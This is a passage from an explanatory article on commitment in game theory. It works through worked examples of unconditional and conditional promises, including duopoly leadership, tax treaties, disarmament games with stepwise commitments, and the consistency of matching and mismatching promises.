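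3. The follower's promise now matters only because it determines how he would respond if the leader chose a different number. All the outcomes that the leader would prefer lie on one side of the follower's responses. In the duopoly, they all require firm 2 to make less than it would. A lower limit on firm 2's output keeps those outcomes out of reach, and dropping the upper limit can only move firm 2's responses further away from them.

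To test an outcome, one then has to ask only whether the leader could do better with another number, given the follower's limit.

### What the two firms can reach

Suppose firm 1 makes 5 units and firm 2 makes 3.5. The price is 3.5, so firm 1 earns 17.5 and firm 2 earns 12.25. Firm 2's best reply to 5 units is 3.5, because 6 − 5/2 = 3.5. Now suppose firm 1 rules out every quantity except 5, and firm 2 rules out every quantity below 3.5.

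If firm 1 had chosen some q above 5, firm 2 would have liked to make less than 3.5 but could not. Firm 1 would then have earned q × (8.5 − q), which falls as q rises above 4.25 and is 15 at 6 units. If firm 1 had chosen a q below 5, firm 2 would have made 6 − q/2 and firm 1 would have earned q × (6 − q/2), which is less than the 17.5 it earns at 5 units. Firm 1 can do no better than 5, so the outcome is implementable.

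Firm 2's promise stops firm 1 from committing to more. Without it, firm 1 would have committed to 6 and firm 2 would have cut back to 3. By promising not to go below 3.5, firm 2 earns 12.25 instead of 9.

| Firm 1 keeps only | Firm 2 rules out | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | less than 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **4.5** | less than 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 16.88 | 14.06 |
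| **5** | less than 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.50 | 12.25 |
| **6** | nothing | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

The only implementable outcomes are those on firm 2's best-reply line from (4,4) to the leader outcome (6,3), and those on firm 1's best-reply line from (4,4) to (3,6). For example, (3, 4.5) is not implementable. Firm 2 is on its best reply there, but firm 1 earns only 13.5. Firm 1 could have earned 14.06 by making 3.75 if firm 2 had promised to make at least 4.5, or 16 by making 4 if firm 2 had promised to make at most 4.5.

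Promises of this kind only let one firm gain at the other's expense, and do not help the firms collude. Their joint profit falls from 32 to 27 down the table, and customers get more of the product at a lower price.

The theory also does not predict which point on the two lines the firms will reach. Bade and colleagues regard this as a strength, because they interpret the implementable outcomes as the agreements two parties can make without an outside enforcer. A forecaster learns only that the price in this market will be between 3 and 4.

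### Do such promises make both players better off?

Players who rule out moves once generally can't reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Bade and colleagues proved this for games with smooth payoffs. The exceptions are outcomes where a player's move is at the edge of their range of possible moves, and coincidences that disappear if the payoffs change slightly.

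At (5, 3.5), firm 2 is producing its best reply, so a small cut in its output would barely reduce its profit and would help firm 1. Firm 1 is producing more than its best reply, so a small cut in its output would help both firms. If firm 1 produced 4.9 and firm 2 produced 3.45, they would earn about 17.9 and 12.6, more than they earn at (5, 3.5). They can't reach this outcome by ruling out outputs, because neither firm would be producing its best reply.

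Promises can still lead to a better outcome than any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Bade and colleagues give the example of two countries that tax mobile capital. Suppose 40 units of capital split evenly if the tax rates are equal, and each percentage point of difference moves one unit to the country with the lower rate. A country with rate t collects t × (20 + s − t) when the other country's rate is s, so its best reply is 10 + s/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both rates are 20 and each country collects 400. If both rates were 30, each would collect 600, but each would then want to undercut the other.

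Now suppose country 1 promises never to tax below 30. Country 2 responds with 25. Country 1 would like to go down to 22.5 but can't, so it stays at 30.

| Country 1's rate | Country 2's rate | Country 1 collects | Country 2 collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| **25** | 22.5 | 437.5 | 506.25 |
| **30** | 25 | 450 | 625 |

Both countries gain, and the one that did not go first gains more, so each would rather let the other make the promise. Both prefer the leader outcome to the middle outcome, which also requires country 2 to promise not to go above 22.5. Even the leader outcome is inefficient, because rates of 32 and 28 would bring in 512 and 672.

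The firms' promises help one firm at the other's expense, because when firm 1 raises its output, firm 2 cuts its own and loses profit. Both countries gain from their promises. When country 1 raises its rate, country 2 raises its own, which sends some of the capital back.

Bade and colleagues interpret such a pair of promises as a tax treaty. The two governments negotiate limits, and each parliament ratifies the treaty only if the limits on its own country are a best reply to the limits on the other. No international authority has to enforce it. Real treaties often set such ranges. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, bound countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by "at least" 5 per cent on average from their 1990 levels.

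The interpretation depends on national law being hard to change. If country 1's parliament could lower the floor after country 2 had settled on 25, country 1 would cut its rate to 22.5 and collect 506.25 instead of 450. Country 2 would foresee this and not settle on 25.

### Gains without a good leader outcome

In the tax example, the countries could have done at least as well if one had moved first. Bade and colleagues show that this is typical. Suppose that each player's payoff always rises, or always falls, as the other's number goes up. Then promises can make both players at least as well off as they are in equilibrium only if one of the leader outcomes also does, or if at least one player's best reply rises over part of the range and falls over another.

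In one game of this kind, player 2 loses 20 points for each unit that player 1 chooses, and player 1 does better when player 2's number is low. In the only equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0.98 and player 2 chooses 0.18, with payoffs of 1.33 and −19.5. If player 2 could lead, he would commit to 1 and player 1 would respond with 0. The payoffs would then be 0 and −0.1, which is much better for player 2 than the equilibrium but worse for player 1. If player 1 could lead, he would choose 4/3, and player 2 would lose more than in equilibrium.

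Suppose instead that player 1 promises not to go below 8/9, so player 2 can no longer drive him down to 0. Player 2 now does best by lowering his own number to 1/9, and player 1's best reply is exactly 8/9. The payoffs are then 1.78 and −17.8, so both players gain. The promise gets player 2 to accept a small reduction in player 1's number, though player 2 would have preferred to reduce it to 0.

### Promises chosen at random

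The four-promise test does not apply to games with a short list of moves, even if players may choose among them at random. When they do, each player's average payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so it has no single peak.

In such games, the players may do better by drawing their promises at random. Ishii gives the following example:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c | Column plays d | Column plays e |
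|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 9, 10 | 0, 11 | −1, 11 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 0, −1 | 6, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **Row plays c** | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 5 | −1, 5 |
| **Row plays d** | 10, 0 | 7, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays e** | 10, −1 | 0, −1 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (e,e), where each player gets 1. If the players choose their promises without randomising, they can also reach (d,d), where each gets 2, by having Row rule out every move except d while Column promises nothing. They can't reach (c,c), which would give Row 3 and Column 4. Column would have to give up d and e, which tempt him away from c, but he would need e to punish Row for keeping e.

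Ishii lets each player choose among three promises with probability 1/3 each. This table gives the moves that follow and the payoffs:

| | Column keeps only a | Column keeps a, b, c | Column keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps a, b** | (a,a): 9, 10 | (b,b): 6, 5 | (b,e): 0, 6 |
| **Row keeps a, b, c, d** | (d,a): 10, 0 | (c,c): 3, 4 | (d,d): 2, 2 |
| **Row keeps everything** | (e,a): 10, −1 | (e,c): 4, 0 | (e,e): 1, 1 |

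Row gets 5 on average from each of his promises, and Column gets 3 from each of his. Neither player can do better with any other promise, so this is an equilibrium. Both get more than they would at (d,d).

The players need to randomise because, as in Matching Pennies, one of them always wants to change their promise. If neither promises anything, Row gains by giving up e. Column then gains by giving up d and e. Row responds by giving up c and d as well, and Column responds by keeping only a. Row would then rather keep every move, and if Row does, so does Column, which returns them to the start.

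Payoffs vary widely around their averages, from 0 to 10 for Row and from −1 to 10 for Column. Ishii concedes that randomised promises are hard to interpret and prefers to let players make unrandomised promises in several rounds.

In his second example, no pair of unrandomised promises is an equilibrium at all:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 5, 7 | 4, 8 | 0, 9 |
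| **Row plays b** | 1, 6 | 8, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Row plays c** | 13, 0 | 12, 2 | 2, 4 |

Without promises, both players mix b and c, and on average Row gets 4 and Column gets 3.5. Row can do better by giving up c, which dominates a. Both players then mix a and b, and Row gets 4.5 and Column 6.5. But if Row gives up c, Column does better by keeping only a, because Row then plays a and Column gets 7. If Column keeps only a, Row does better by keeping c, which gives him 13. If Row keeps c, Column does best by promising nothing, which brings them back to the game without promises.

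The original equilibrium of this game no longer holds once players can make promises, because it requires them to randomise. A player cannot commit to particular odds by ruling out moves, so neither can keep the other from deviating, as players can when they keep only a single move. An equilibrium in randomised promises must still exist. There are finitely many promises, and one can fix the equilibrium that the players would reach after each pair of them. Choosing a promise is then a finite game, so Nash's theorem applies.

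## Does it help to give up moves step by step?

In the game by Ishii that has no equilibrium in unrandomised promises, one player always wants to change his promise once he knows the other's. A second round of promises removes this problem. Row gives up c in the first round, and Column responds in the second by keeping only a. Row would now like to play c, but he has given it up, so he plays a. Row gets 5 and Column gets 7, which is more than either gets without promises.

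Disarmament treaties rely on a similar idea. A country that scraps all its weapons at once is defenceless if its rival doesn't follow, so the two sides usually disarm in stages that leave neither too exposed. Bade and colleagues trace this argument to Schelling. A small commitment may encourage the other side to make one too, and does little harm if the other side doesn't.

### Disarmament games

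Deng and Conitzer turned this idea into a game. Two players take turns, and a player whose turn it is either gives up one or more of his moves for good or stops the process. Once someone stops it, they play the game that remains. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with a third move called Painful:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
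| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row plays Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defect strictly dominates the other two moves, so without promises both players defect and get 1. Suppose Row gives up Defect. If Column then stopped the process, he would defect, and Row would play Painful, which gives Row 0.5 against a defector, while cooperating gives 0. Column would get only 0.5, so he gives up Defect as well. Cooperate is now each player's best move whatever the other does, so both cooperate and get 3. Row therefore has no reason to stop at the start, which would give him only 1.

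Giving up Defect works here because Row can still use Painful to punish a defector. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, he would have only Cooperate left, and Column would defect and get 4. With Painful, the players don't need to take turns. If both were supposed to give up Defect at the same time and Row kept it, Column would play Painful, and Row would get 0.5 instead of 3.

Deng and Conitzer proved that a longer path of promises can be part of a Nash equilibrium if and only if it ends in an equilibrium of the remaining game and, at every step, the player whose turn it is has a security level (the payoff he can guarantee himself) no higher than his payoff at the end. If his security level were higher, he would stop and take it. Otherwise, the other player can deter him from leaving the path by threatening to end the process and hold him to that level. Giving up different moves first would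 not help him, because having fewer moves can't raise his security level.

Along the path above, the player to move has a security level of 0.5, then 0.5, then 0.1, all well below 3. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Column's security level rises to 4 once Row has given up Defect, so the path fails.

### Why a safe path can be hard to find

This test makes a proposed path easy to check, because the path can't have more steps than the players have moves, and a linear program gives the security level at each step. Finding a path is harder. If each player has only one turn, there is one candidate, in which each player gives up all the required moves in that turn. With three turns, the player who goes first also goes last, and he can divide his moves between his two turns in any way. If he has 50 moves to give up, there are over a quadrillion ways to divide them.

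Deng and Conitzer proved that the problem is *NP-complete*, both with three turns and with no limit on turns. This means a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method that always found one would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method. One of these asks whether half the points of a network can include at least one end of every link. Deng and Conitzer translate any network into a game in which Row has one tempting move for each point, and Column has one for each link. Row has to give up all his tempting moves over two turns, and Column has to give up all of his in between.

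If the points that Row keeps after his first turn leave some link untouched, Column can stop and safely play that link. If Row keeps more than half the points, he can do better by stopping at his second turn. A safe path therefore exists only if some set of at most half the points touches every link. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study the related problem of finding disarmament that is sure to leave neither player worse off.

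### Giving up a little at a time

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no third move to punish with, but the players can lower their maximum probability of defecting. Deng and Conitzer suggest tying a move to something outside the game, such as the weather. If 30 per cent of days are cloudy and a player can't defect on cloudy days, he defects at most 70 per cent of the time. The probability can also stand for a quantity, such as the share of its budget that a country spends on weapons.

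Let p be Row's cap on Defect and q Column's cap. Defecting is still the better move, so each player defects as often as his cap allows. With the original payoffs, Row then gets

3 + p − 3q

and Column gets 3 + q − 3p. A player who lowers his cap by 0.1 loses 0.1 and gives the other player 0.3. If both caps fell to zero, each player would get 3.

But if both players know which cut is the last, the player who is supposed to make it won't, because he would get nothing in return. The other player then has no reason to make the cut before it, and so on back to the first, so neither player ever makes a cut. The same reasoning applies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

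The remedy is to keep the players from knowing which cut is the last. The players take turns cutting their caps, each multiplying his own by a factor k below 1. After each cut, a public random draw ends the process with probability h, in which case they play the game with their current caps. If either player fails to make his cut, the other stops the process.

Suppose both caps are at x and it is Row's turn. His cut costs him (1 − k)x. With probability 1 − h the process continues and Column makes an equal cut, which is worth three times as much to Row. Row is therefore willing to cut if 3(1 − h) is at least 1, which means that h is at most 2/3. Column's position is slightly worse, because Row's next cut will be smaller than Column's by the factor k. Column is willing to cut if 3(1 − h)k is at least 1. The two conditions are

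h ≤ 2/3 and 1/(3(1 − h)) ≤ k < 1.

With h = 0.1, k has to be at least 0.37, so halving the cap each time is slow enough. If Row makes the first cut, he then expects 2.43 and Column expects 2.76. With h = 0.01, they expect 2.93 and 2.97. The threat to stop is credible here because a player who expects the other to stop would only lower his own payoff by cutting further.

As h approaches zero, the players come close to an ideal process that never ends, in which nobody deviates as long as stopping never gives a player more than the eventual outcome. For this ideal process, Deng and Conitzer prove a *folk theorem*: for any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than his security level, the disarmament game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets at least his payoff from that pair. The classic folk theorems require repeated play, but here the players play the game only once.

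The proof gives a method for choosing the caps. Each player in turn lowers his caps towards the strategy he would use at the target, and stops when the other player's security level has risen to that player's target payoff. At the end, each player's security level equals his target payoff, so every equilibrium of the remaining game gives him at least that much. A computer can work out each cut quickly. The players can stop after a fixed number of rounds if they accept an approximate equilibrium, though ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many rounds.

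### When the players stop short of full cooperation

The theorem guarantees "at least" the target payoffs because the players sometimes have to settle on something better. Suppose the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 12 instead of 4. If both players cap their probability of defecting at 1/2, and each defects with that probability, the four outcomes are equally likely and each player's expected payoff is (3 + 0 + 12 + 1)/4 = 4. This is more than the 3 from full cooperation, so neither player would lower the cap to zero. They can't skip this stage either, because if one player made a large cut, the other would have a strong incentive to stop cutting.

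The players can reach 4 each if Row always lowers its cap just far enough that Column would get exactly 4 by stopping, and Column then lowers its own cap to match. If both caps are at p, the next cap is (9p − 1)/(8p + 3).

| Cuts made by each player | Both caps | Payoff to each if they stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0.73 | 3.13 |
| **2** | 0.63 | 3.61 |
| **3** | 0.58 | 3.79 |
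| **4** | 0.55 | 3.87 |
| **No end** | 0.5 | 4 |

Column gains nothing by stopping early, and Row would lose. Row can give Column a reason to continue by making each cut slightly smaller.

### Weapons instead of moves

A country that gives up a missile loses every plan that uses it, so Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, let the players remove resources. In their first example, each player has two weapons, x and y. Using x adds 1 to its owner's payoff and subtracts 2 from the other player's. Using y only subtracts 2 from the other player's payoff. If nobody disarms, both use x and each gets −1.

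Suppose that Row first scraps x, Column then scraps x and y, and Row finally scraps y, once Column has nothing left to use. If Column instead kept both moves and used x, Row could answer with y without lowering his own payoff, and Column would get 1 − 2 = −1. If Column goes along, both players get 0.

If the players have only x, they can't use this schedule, because whoever scraps it first can be exploited by the other. If x can be divided, as a stockpile can, they can take turns scrapping half of what they have left. Once Row has made a cut, Column gets 0 if he stops, the same as if both disarm completely. If the process might end early, each cut has to be a little smaller than half.

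The folk theorem for divisible resources holds for any number of players, and the process converges faster than with caps on probabilities. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of extra rounds. The shortest schedule is easy to find with two players, but with many players the problem is NP-complete, even if each has only one resource. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will disarm, because there is always another equilibrium in which nobody gives up anything. Deng and Conitzer think it reasonable that players will choose a better one if they can find it.

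### Would anyone carry out the threats?

The general results of 2017 use Nash equilibrium, so they allow a player to threaten a punishment that he would not want to carry out. Suppose that in the example with two weapons, using y also lowers its owner's payoff by 1. If Row scraps x, and Column keeps everything and uses x, Row can still push Column down to −1 by using y, so the path passes the test of security levels. But this punishment would lower Row's own payoff by 1 and gain him nothing. Column expects Row not to use y, so he refuses to disarm and gets 1. Row foresees this and keeps x.

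Deng and Conitzer acknowledged the problem in their paper on resources and replaced the ordinary security level with one "against a self-preserving player", which counts only the punishments that the other player would be willing to carry out. With this change, the folk theorem for divisible resources also holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium. They say it is not clear how to extend this to games in general. One obstacle is that even finding the Nash equilibria of the game that remains after a deviation can be very hard.

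The weakness doesn't affect every example. Row prefers Painful to cooperating with a defector, and in the prisoner's dilemma with caps, both players want to defect as much as they can once the process stops. In those games, the step-by-step promises pass the stricter test.

### Do extra rounds change anything?

Bade and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their model, two players make promises simultaneously in each round and cannot take back earlier ones. Bade and colleagues proved that adding rounds after the first does not change which outcomes the players can reach. The 2009 published version of their paper repeats this result.

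The theorem covers games in which each player chooses a number and has a single best reply to each choice by the other, as in the duopoly. Suppose the two firms plan to lower their ceilings together from 4 units to 3 over ten rounds. In the last round, either firm gains by leaving its ceiling a little above 3, as it did with only one round, so the last cut fails.

The general proof uses the same argument. If neither player ended up on his best reply, the last one to tighten a limit that now constrains him could have gained by tightening it slightly less. So at least one player must be on his best reply, as with a single round. Since the other can commit to his final number at once, the extra rounds add nothing.

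This argument doesn't apply to Deng and Conitzer's process because nobody knows which round is the last. In the prisoner's dilemma with caps, a player's payoff rises steadily with his own probability of defecting, so the assumptions of Bade and colleagues hold. Their theorem implies that a fixed number of rounds can't bring about cooperation, which Deng and Conitzer also found before they added the random ending.

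Cooperation can remain incomplete even when players don't know when the game will end. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, and earn payoffs along the way. In the best symmetric equilibrium, cooperation rises gradually. If payoffs are smooth, it never reaches the efficient level, however patient the players are.

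The duopoly shows why smooth payoffs matter. When both firms make 3.5 units, a firm loses about 1.5 per unit it cuts and gains 3.5 per unit its rival cuts. When both make 3 units, both figures are 3. Just above 3 units, a firm would lose almost as much from its own cut as it hoped to gain from its rival's next one, so even slight impatience is enough to stop it. In the prisoner's dilemma with caps, a player gains three times as much from the other player's cut as it loses from its own, all the way down to zero.

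### Games with a short list of moves

The theorem also fails when players choose from a short list of moves, even if they know the number of rounds. In such games a player can't stop slightly short, because there may be no move close to the one he is supposed to keep. If he keeps one extra move, the other player may respond completely differently.

Ishii makes this point with his game of five moves each. With one round of unrandomised promises, the players could do no better than (d,d). With four rounds they can reach (a,a):

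| Round | Promise | What they would play if promising ended here | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any promise** | – | (e,e) | 1, 1 |
| **1** | Row gives up e | (d,d) | 2, 2 |
| **2** | Column gives up d and e | (c,c) | 3, 4 |
| **3** | Row gives up c and d | (b,b) | 6, 5 |
| **4** | Column gives up b and c | (a,a) | 9, 10 |

Each promise benefits the player who makes it, even if no further promise follows. With a single round, the players could not reach (c,c) because Column could not give up e and still punish Row with it. With two rounds, Row gives up e first, while Column still has it, and Column can then give it up safely.

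The order can matter as much as the number of rounds. Dutta and Ishii give this example:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3, 3 | 0, 7 | −3, 2 |
| **Row plays b** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Row plays c** | 7, −3 | −1, −2 | −4, −4 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (b,b), where each player gets 1. To reach (a,a), Row has to give up c and Column has to give up b. If Column gave up b first, Row would commit to c, Column could do no better than a, and Row would get 7. If Row gives up c first, Column would still prefer to play b, but Row would answer with b and both would get 1. Column therefore gives up b, and they reach (a,a), where each player gets 3.

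### Promises that nobody has to make

In all these examples, extra rounds add to the outcomes the players could already reach. In *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination*, Dutta and Ishii (2016) found two classes of games in which only the efficient outcome remains. One consists of pure coordination games, in which both players rank all outcomes in the same order. The other includes the stag hunt.

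Their rules differ from those of Bade and colleagues in three ways. A small amount is deducted from a player's payoff for every round in which he rules out moves. He can also publicly give up the right to make further promises, with no deduction. Promising ends only when nobody who still has that right wants to rule out more moves.

In the stag hunt, Artemis and Calliope each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, and a lone rabbit hunter gets 8. Suppose neither makes a promise and both are going to hunt rabbits. Artemis can then give up rabbits. Calliope will hunt stag, because 9 is more than 8, and Artemis will get almost 9 instead of 7.

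Suppose instead that both plan to give up stag. Artemis can avoid the cost of a promise by not making one, since she would hunt rabbits with Calliope anyway. If only one of them makes a promise, she does better by giving up rabbits than by giving up stag. Every plan that ends with both hunting rabbits therefore fails. The two women can hunt stag without promising anything, because each knows that the other could have brought this about by giving up rabbits.

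This argument also answers Aumann's objection to cheap talk, which is that Artemis would say "stag" even if she planned to hunt rabbits. She would not give up the option of hunting rabbits if she planned to use it.

With more than two moves, a small cost is not enough. Suppose that each player has moves a, b, c and d. Row and Column get 5 and 7 if both play a, 4 and 3 if both play b, 2 and 2 if both play c, and 10 and 13 if both play d. If their moves don't match, both get less than they would from any match. With a single round of promises, both might keep only a and b and then play a. Each gives up d because he expects that if he kept all his moves, they would both play b.

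Allowing several rounds and letting players renounce further promises removes this fear. If Row renounces further promises and keeps all his moves, only Column can still promise. Column has kept a and b, and can commit to a by giving up b. Row then gets 5 without giving up any moves, so he won't follow the original plan. Dutta and Ishii prove that only (d,d) survives.

Their result assumes that players don't randomise their promises, and that renouncing further promises costs less than ruling out a move. If players randomise, inefficient outcomes can return.

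In other models, players coordinate because they move at different times. Dutta and Ishii describe the model of *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* as one where players get chances to revise their planned moves at random moments before a deadline. In Dutta and Ishii's own model, players can coordinate even though they move simultaneously in every round.

*Sequential commitment games* (2017) examines whether, in games where players take turns, there is a good order in which to offer them the chance to commit. The procedure goes through the game's decision points in a prescribed order, and at each one the player who moves there may commit to a move or leave the choice open. With two players who are never indifferent between outcomes, one such order always leads to an efficient outcome, which is the only subgame-perfect outcome. This result does not hold for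 games with four players.

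## Can every set of conditional promises be kept?

Unconditional promises made by different players can't conflict, because none depends on what anyone else does. If each player's own promises leave him at least one strategy, the players can keep all their promises together. A player can still contradict himself, for example by promising to play each of his two moves with probability at most 0.4, since the two probabilities must add up to 1.

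Promises about how to respond to the other players' moves can clash. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, the first ad requires p₁ = p₂ − 50 and the second requires p₂ = p₁ − 50. Together they require p₁ = p₁ − 100, which is impossible. Either shop could keep its promise if the other simply charged $500. If both tried to keep their promises, one would cut its price to $450, the other to $400, the first to $350, and so on without end, according to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of their paper.

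Now suppose each shop adds that its price will never go below zero. The price cuts then stop when both prices reach zero, and this is the only pair of prices that keeps both promises. If one shop charged more than zero, it would have to charge $50 less than the other. The other's price would then also be above zero, so that shop would have to charge $50 less than the first, which is impossible.

### Matching and mismatching

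In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond to the other's move in four ways. He can always cooperate, always defect, match the other's move, or mismatch it by doing the opposite. This table shows which outcomes keep both promises, with C for Cooperate, D for Defect and Row's move first:

| | Column always cooperates | Column matches | Column mismatches | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
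| **Row always cooperates** | (C,C) | (C,C) | (C,D) | (C,D) |
| **Row matches** | (C,C) | (C,C) or (D,D) | none | (D,D) |
| **Row mismatches** | (D,C) | none | (C,D) or (D,C) | (C,D) |
| **Row always defects** | (D,C) | (D,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) |

Twelve of the sixteen pairs of promises lead to exactly one outcome. If both players promise to match, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If Row promises to match and Column promises to mismatch, every outcome breaks one of the promises, because Row's requires their moves to be the same and Column's requires them to differ.

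### The general condition

Let r₁(a₂) be the move that Row has promised to make if Column plays a₂, and r₂(a₁) the move that Column has promised if Row plays a₁. The profile (a₁,a₂) keeps both promises if and only if

a₁ = r₁(a₂) and a₂ = r₂(a₁).

Mathematicians call such a profile a *fixed point* of the two rules, because applying the rules to it gives the same profile back. We can look for one by starting with a move by Row, finding Column's promised response, and then finding Row's promised response to that. The promises are consistent if and only if some move by Row leads back to itself. Neither of our examples has such a move. When Row matches and Column mismatches, C leads to D and D leads to C. With the two shops, every price leads to one that is $100 lower.

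A conditional promise may also leave a player several moves. A shop that promises only to charge no more than its competitor can choose any price up to that limit, and two such shops both keep their promises whenever they charge the same price. In general, the players keep all their promises in a profile if each player's move is among those his promise allows, given what the others do. The suitors described earlier each promise to stay away from the others' partners as long as everyone else in the coalition does, so they can keep their promises by all staying away.

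Nash equilibrium is a special case of this condition. If every player promises to play his best reply to whatever the others do, the profiles in which all the players keep their promises are exactly the Nash equilibria. In the duopoly described earlier, two such promises lead to 4 units each. In Matching Pennies, Row's best reply is to match and Column's is to mismatch, so without randomising they can't both keep such promises.

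### When the players can be sure of a consistent profile

If each player's moves are ordered from a lowest to a highest, and nobody's promised move goes down when another player's move goes up, at least one profile keeps all the promises. To see why when the number of moves is finite, start with every player at the lowest move and have them all apply their rules repeatedly. Nobody can go down at the first step. Higher moves call for responses that are at least as high, so nobody goes down at any later step either. Since the number of moves is finite, the players must eventually stop changing their moves, and they stop at a fixed point, which is a profile that keeps every promise. The mathematician Alfred Tarski proved a more general version that also covers intervals of numbers.

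Undercutting is a rule of this kind, since each shop's price rises with the other's. The original ads failed because there was no lowest price at which the cuts could stop.

Two mismatchers, who each promise to do the opposite of the other, can also both keep their promises, because the two reversals cancel out. With three players, the reversals may not cancel. If three people sit in a circle and each promises to do the opposite of the person on his left, they can't all keep their promises.

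Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used in his 1951 proof, guarantees that a consistent profile exists if each player chooses from a closed, bounded interval, such as the probabilities from 0 to 1, and the promised responses change without jumps. Suppose Row promises to cooperate with the same probability as Column, and Column promises to cooperate with 1 minus Row's probability. If p and q are the two probabilities, then p = q and q = 1 − p, so both must be 1/2. The players can then keep their promises about probabilities, but each time they play, their moves are either the same or different. This breaks either Row's original promise to match Column's move or Column's original promise to do the opposite of Row.

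If a player's promised probability of cooperating can jump when the other player's changes slightly, it may be impossible to keep every promise. Suppose Row promises to cooperate for certain if q, Column's probability of cooperating, is above 1/2, and to defect for certain otherwise. Column promises to defect for certain if p, Row's probability of cooperating, is above 1/2, and to cooperate for certain otherwise. If Row cooperates, Column must defect, so Row must defect. If Row defects, Column must cooperate, so Row must cooperate.

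### Promises about who is bound

The same difficulty can arise even if players try to avoid these loops by making their promises depend on each other's promises instead of each other's moves. Contracts use such promises, since each party has to honour the contract only if the other is also bound.

Suppose Row is bound exactly when Column is, and Column is bound exactly when Row is. Then either both are bound or neither is, as with two matchers. Now suppose Column's clause stays the same, but Row is bound exactly when Column is not. If Row is bound, then Column is bound, which releases Row. If Row is not bound, then Column is not bound, which binds Row. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the two clauses cannot both hold.

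Looser wording can make the promises consistent without solving the problem. If one player says "I am bound only if you are not" and the other says "I am bound only if you are", both statements are true when nobody is bound, but then the promises restrict nobody.

### Howard's levels

The game theorist Nigel Howard wanted players to be able to match each other's moves even in a game they play only once. But a player can't react to a move that the other makes at the same moment, as Kalai and colleagues explain. In 1971 Howard got round this by arranging the players' choices in levels. At level 0 a player chooses a move. At level 1 he chooses a rule for responding to the other player's moves, at level 2 a rule for responding to the other player's level-1 rules, and so on. Howard called the resulting games *metagames*.

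If the players are one level apart, their rules always lead to exactly one outcome. Suppose Column picks one of the four rules in the table above, and Row picks a rule for responding to Column's rule, such as "cooperate if Column matches, and defect otherwise". If Column chooses to match, Row cooperates, so Column cooperates too.

With the payoffs used earlier, this is an equilibrium in which both players get 3. Row would get 1 by defecting, since Column would match. If Column switched to always cooperating or to mismatching, Row would defect, and Column would cooperate and get 0. If Column switched to always defecting, both would defect and Column would get 1. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, showed that cooperation is an equilibrium of the full metagame and called this solution descriptive, not normative.

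The number of rules grows very quickly with the level. In a game with two moves each, there are 4 rules at level 1, 16 at level 2 and 65,536 at level 3, and the number at level 4 has almost 20,000 digits. The players also can't both use rules of the same level. If both choose level-1 rules, one may promise to match the other's move while the other promises to mismatch, and no pair of moves keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues think that the complexity of Howard's model may explain why it has had few applications.

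### Responding to the text of a promise

Kalai and colleagues have a simpler solution. Each player chooses a *commitment device*, which picks his move based on the other player's device instead of the move that device produces. For example, each shop's ad could contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. There is no loop, because nobody can change the posted prices once the newspaper is out.

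The same idea makes the contracts consistent. Kalai and colleagues describe an estate agent's office with a stack of contracts. A buyer and a seller each sign one, and the sale goes through only if they signed the same one. Whether somebody has signed doesn't depend on who is bound.

Under the new rule, though, a shop no longer promises to be cheaper than its competitor. Both shops sell at $450, so a customer who expected either to undercut the other will be disappointed. Somebody also has to refuse ads that don't determine a price, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the newspaper or a legal authority could do this.

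A player who conditions on devices can also treat two people differently even when they behave the same way. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple can play the prisoner's dilemma themselves or hire lawyers, who know each other's types. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else, including a spouse who has no lawyer and intends to cooperate.

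### A rule for disagreement

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, let players condition on each other's moves and add a rule for cases in which their promises don't settle the outcome. If exactly one profile keeps all the promises, the players play it. If several do and everybody likes one of them at least as much as the others, they play that one, so two players who each promise to match the other's move in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate. Any other case is a *disagreement*, and everybody gets the worst payoff in the game. A conditional strategy equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose these conditional promises.

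Every game has such an equilibrium, even if nobody randomises. In Matching Pennies, Column can commit to heads while Row promises to match. Row wins 1 and Column loses 1. Column would also lose 1 by committing to tails, or by promising to mismatch, which would cause a disagreement.

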